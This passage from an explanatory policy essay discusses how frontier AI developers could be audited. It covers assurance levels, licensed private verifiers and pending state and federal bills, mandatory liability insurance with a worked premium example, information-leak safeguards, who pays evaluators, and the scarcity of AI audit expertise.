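At Barings, nobody checked whether managers had acted on the internal auditors' warning about Leeson. A board that sets up an audit team should therefore also have it check whether managers have fixed earlier problems and report any that remain.

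### Licensed verifiers and their customers

An audit is more useful if readers know how deeply the auditor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels, each giving more confidence in the findings than the last. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Besides products on sale, audits would cover security, the internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. That scope would include problems like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which testing the model itself would not reveal.

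Other proposals would have governments license private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a scheme in which the state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update technical standards faster.

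The proposals have reached different stages:

- In the US Congress, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.
- In California, SB 813 failed. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an organisation accredited by the state attorney general.
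- Connecticut enacted a pilot in the spring of 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under these schemes. A verifier that refused too many certificates could lose customers. This danger would be greatest under a law like SB 813, because protection from lawsuits could be worth far more to a developer than the certificate costs.

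A government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to detect the leniency. It could have someone else repeat a random share of the tests, as researchers did in Gujarat. It could also assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a common fund. Audits can still be useful when the client pays. Auditors of US listed companies seem to reduce misreporting about internal controls even though their clients pay them, but the board's audit committee, rather than management, hires the auditor, and the PCAOB inspects the auditor's work.

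### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. The insurer could demand access to safety tests before offering cover, charge more for weak controls, or refuse to insure the developer. If the law required insurance, a refusal could keep the developer from operating.

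This gives insurers a better incentive than verifiers, at least for harms that they would have to pay for. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion. An accident that would cost $500 million has a 2% chance of happening in a year, and a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion has a 0.1% chance:

| Event | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million accident | $10 million | $10 million |
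| $100 billion catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for ten times as much expected harm, but a developer could lower its premium more by preventing the smaller accident. Higher coverage would reduce this problem, though no insurer could pay for every possible catastrophe. Insurers also have little data on AI disasters and pay only when the developer is legally liable, so they might miss the risks that most worry AI researchers.

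Insurers usually keep their assessments private. A regulator could require them to disclose when they refuse coverage or sharply raise premiums, which would warn the public without revealing the developer's secrets.

### Leaks, cost and too few experts

Companies have good reason to limit outside access, because an evaluator who works with several laboratories could carry one laboratory's methods to another, even by accident. Anthropic limits this risk by admitting only a small METR team under an enforceable contract, and METR's other employees are kept apart from that team's work. A company can also keep documents on its own devices and redact only technical details that would help competitors. These measures reduce the risk, though they don't eliminate it, without giving the company control over the evaluator's conclusions.

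Thorough reviews take a lot of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed only the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to 春夏冬's report, SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Unlike a large laboratory, a small developer probably couldn't handle this much work, which is a good reason to limit the most demanding audits to companies whose models could do the most damage.

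It is less clear who should pay outside evaluators. METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing compensation for its risk assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic would prefer evaluators to be paid by the government or from a fund with several contributors, but neither arrangement exists yet. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access, and may soften its criticism to keep that access.

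The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both reviews. The companies can also hire the evaluators or buy their organisations. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Lawmakers could introduce audits gradually, as Illinois is doing, and use the time to train more auditors. In the meantime, auditors without AI expertise can do some checks. They can find out whether a safety filter was switched on, whether the company has a complete list of its test transcripts, and whether managers fixed the last problem they promised to fix.
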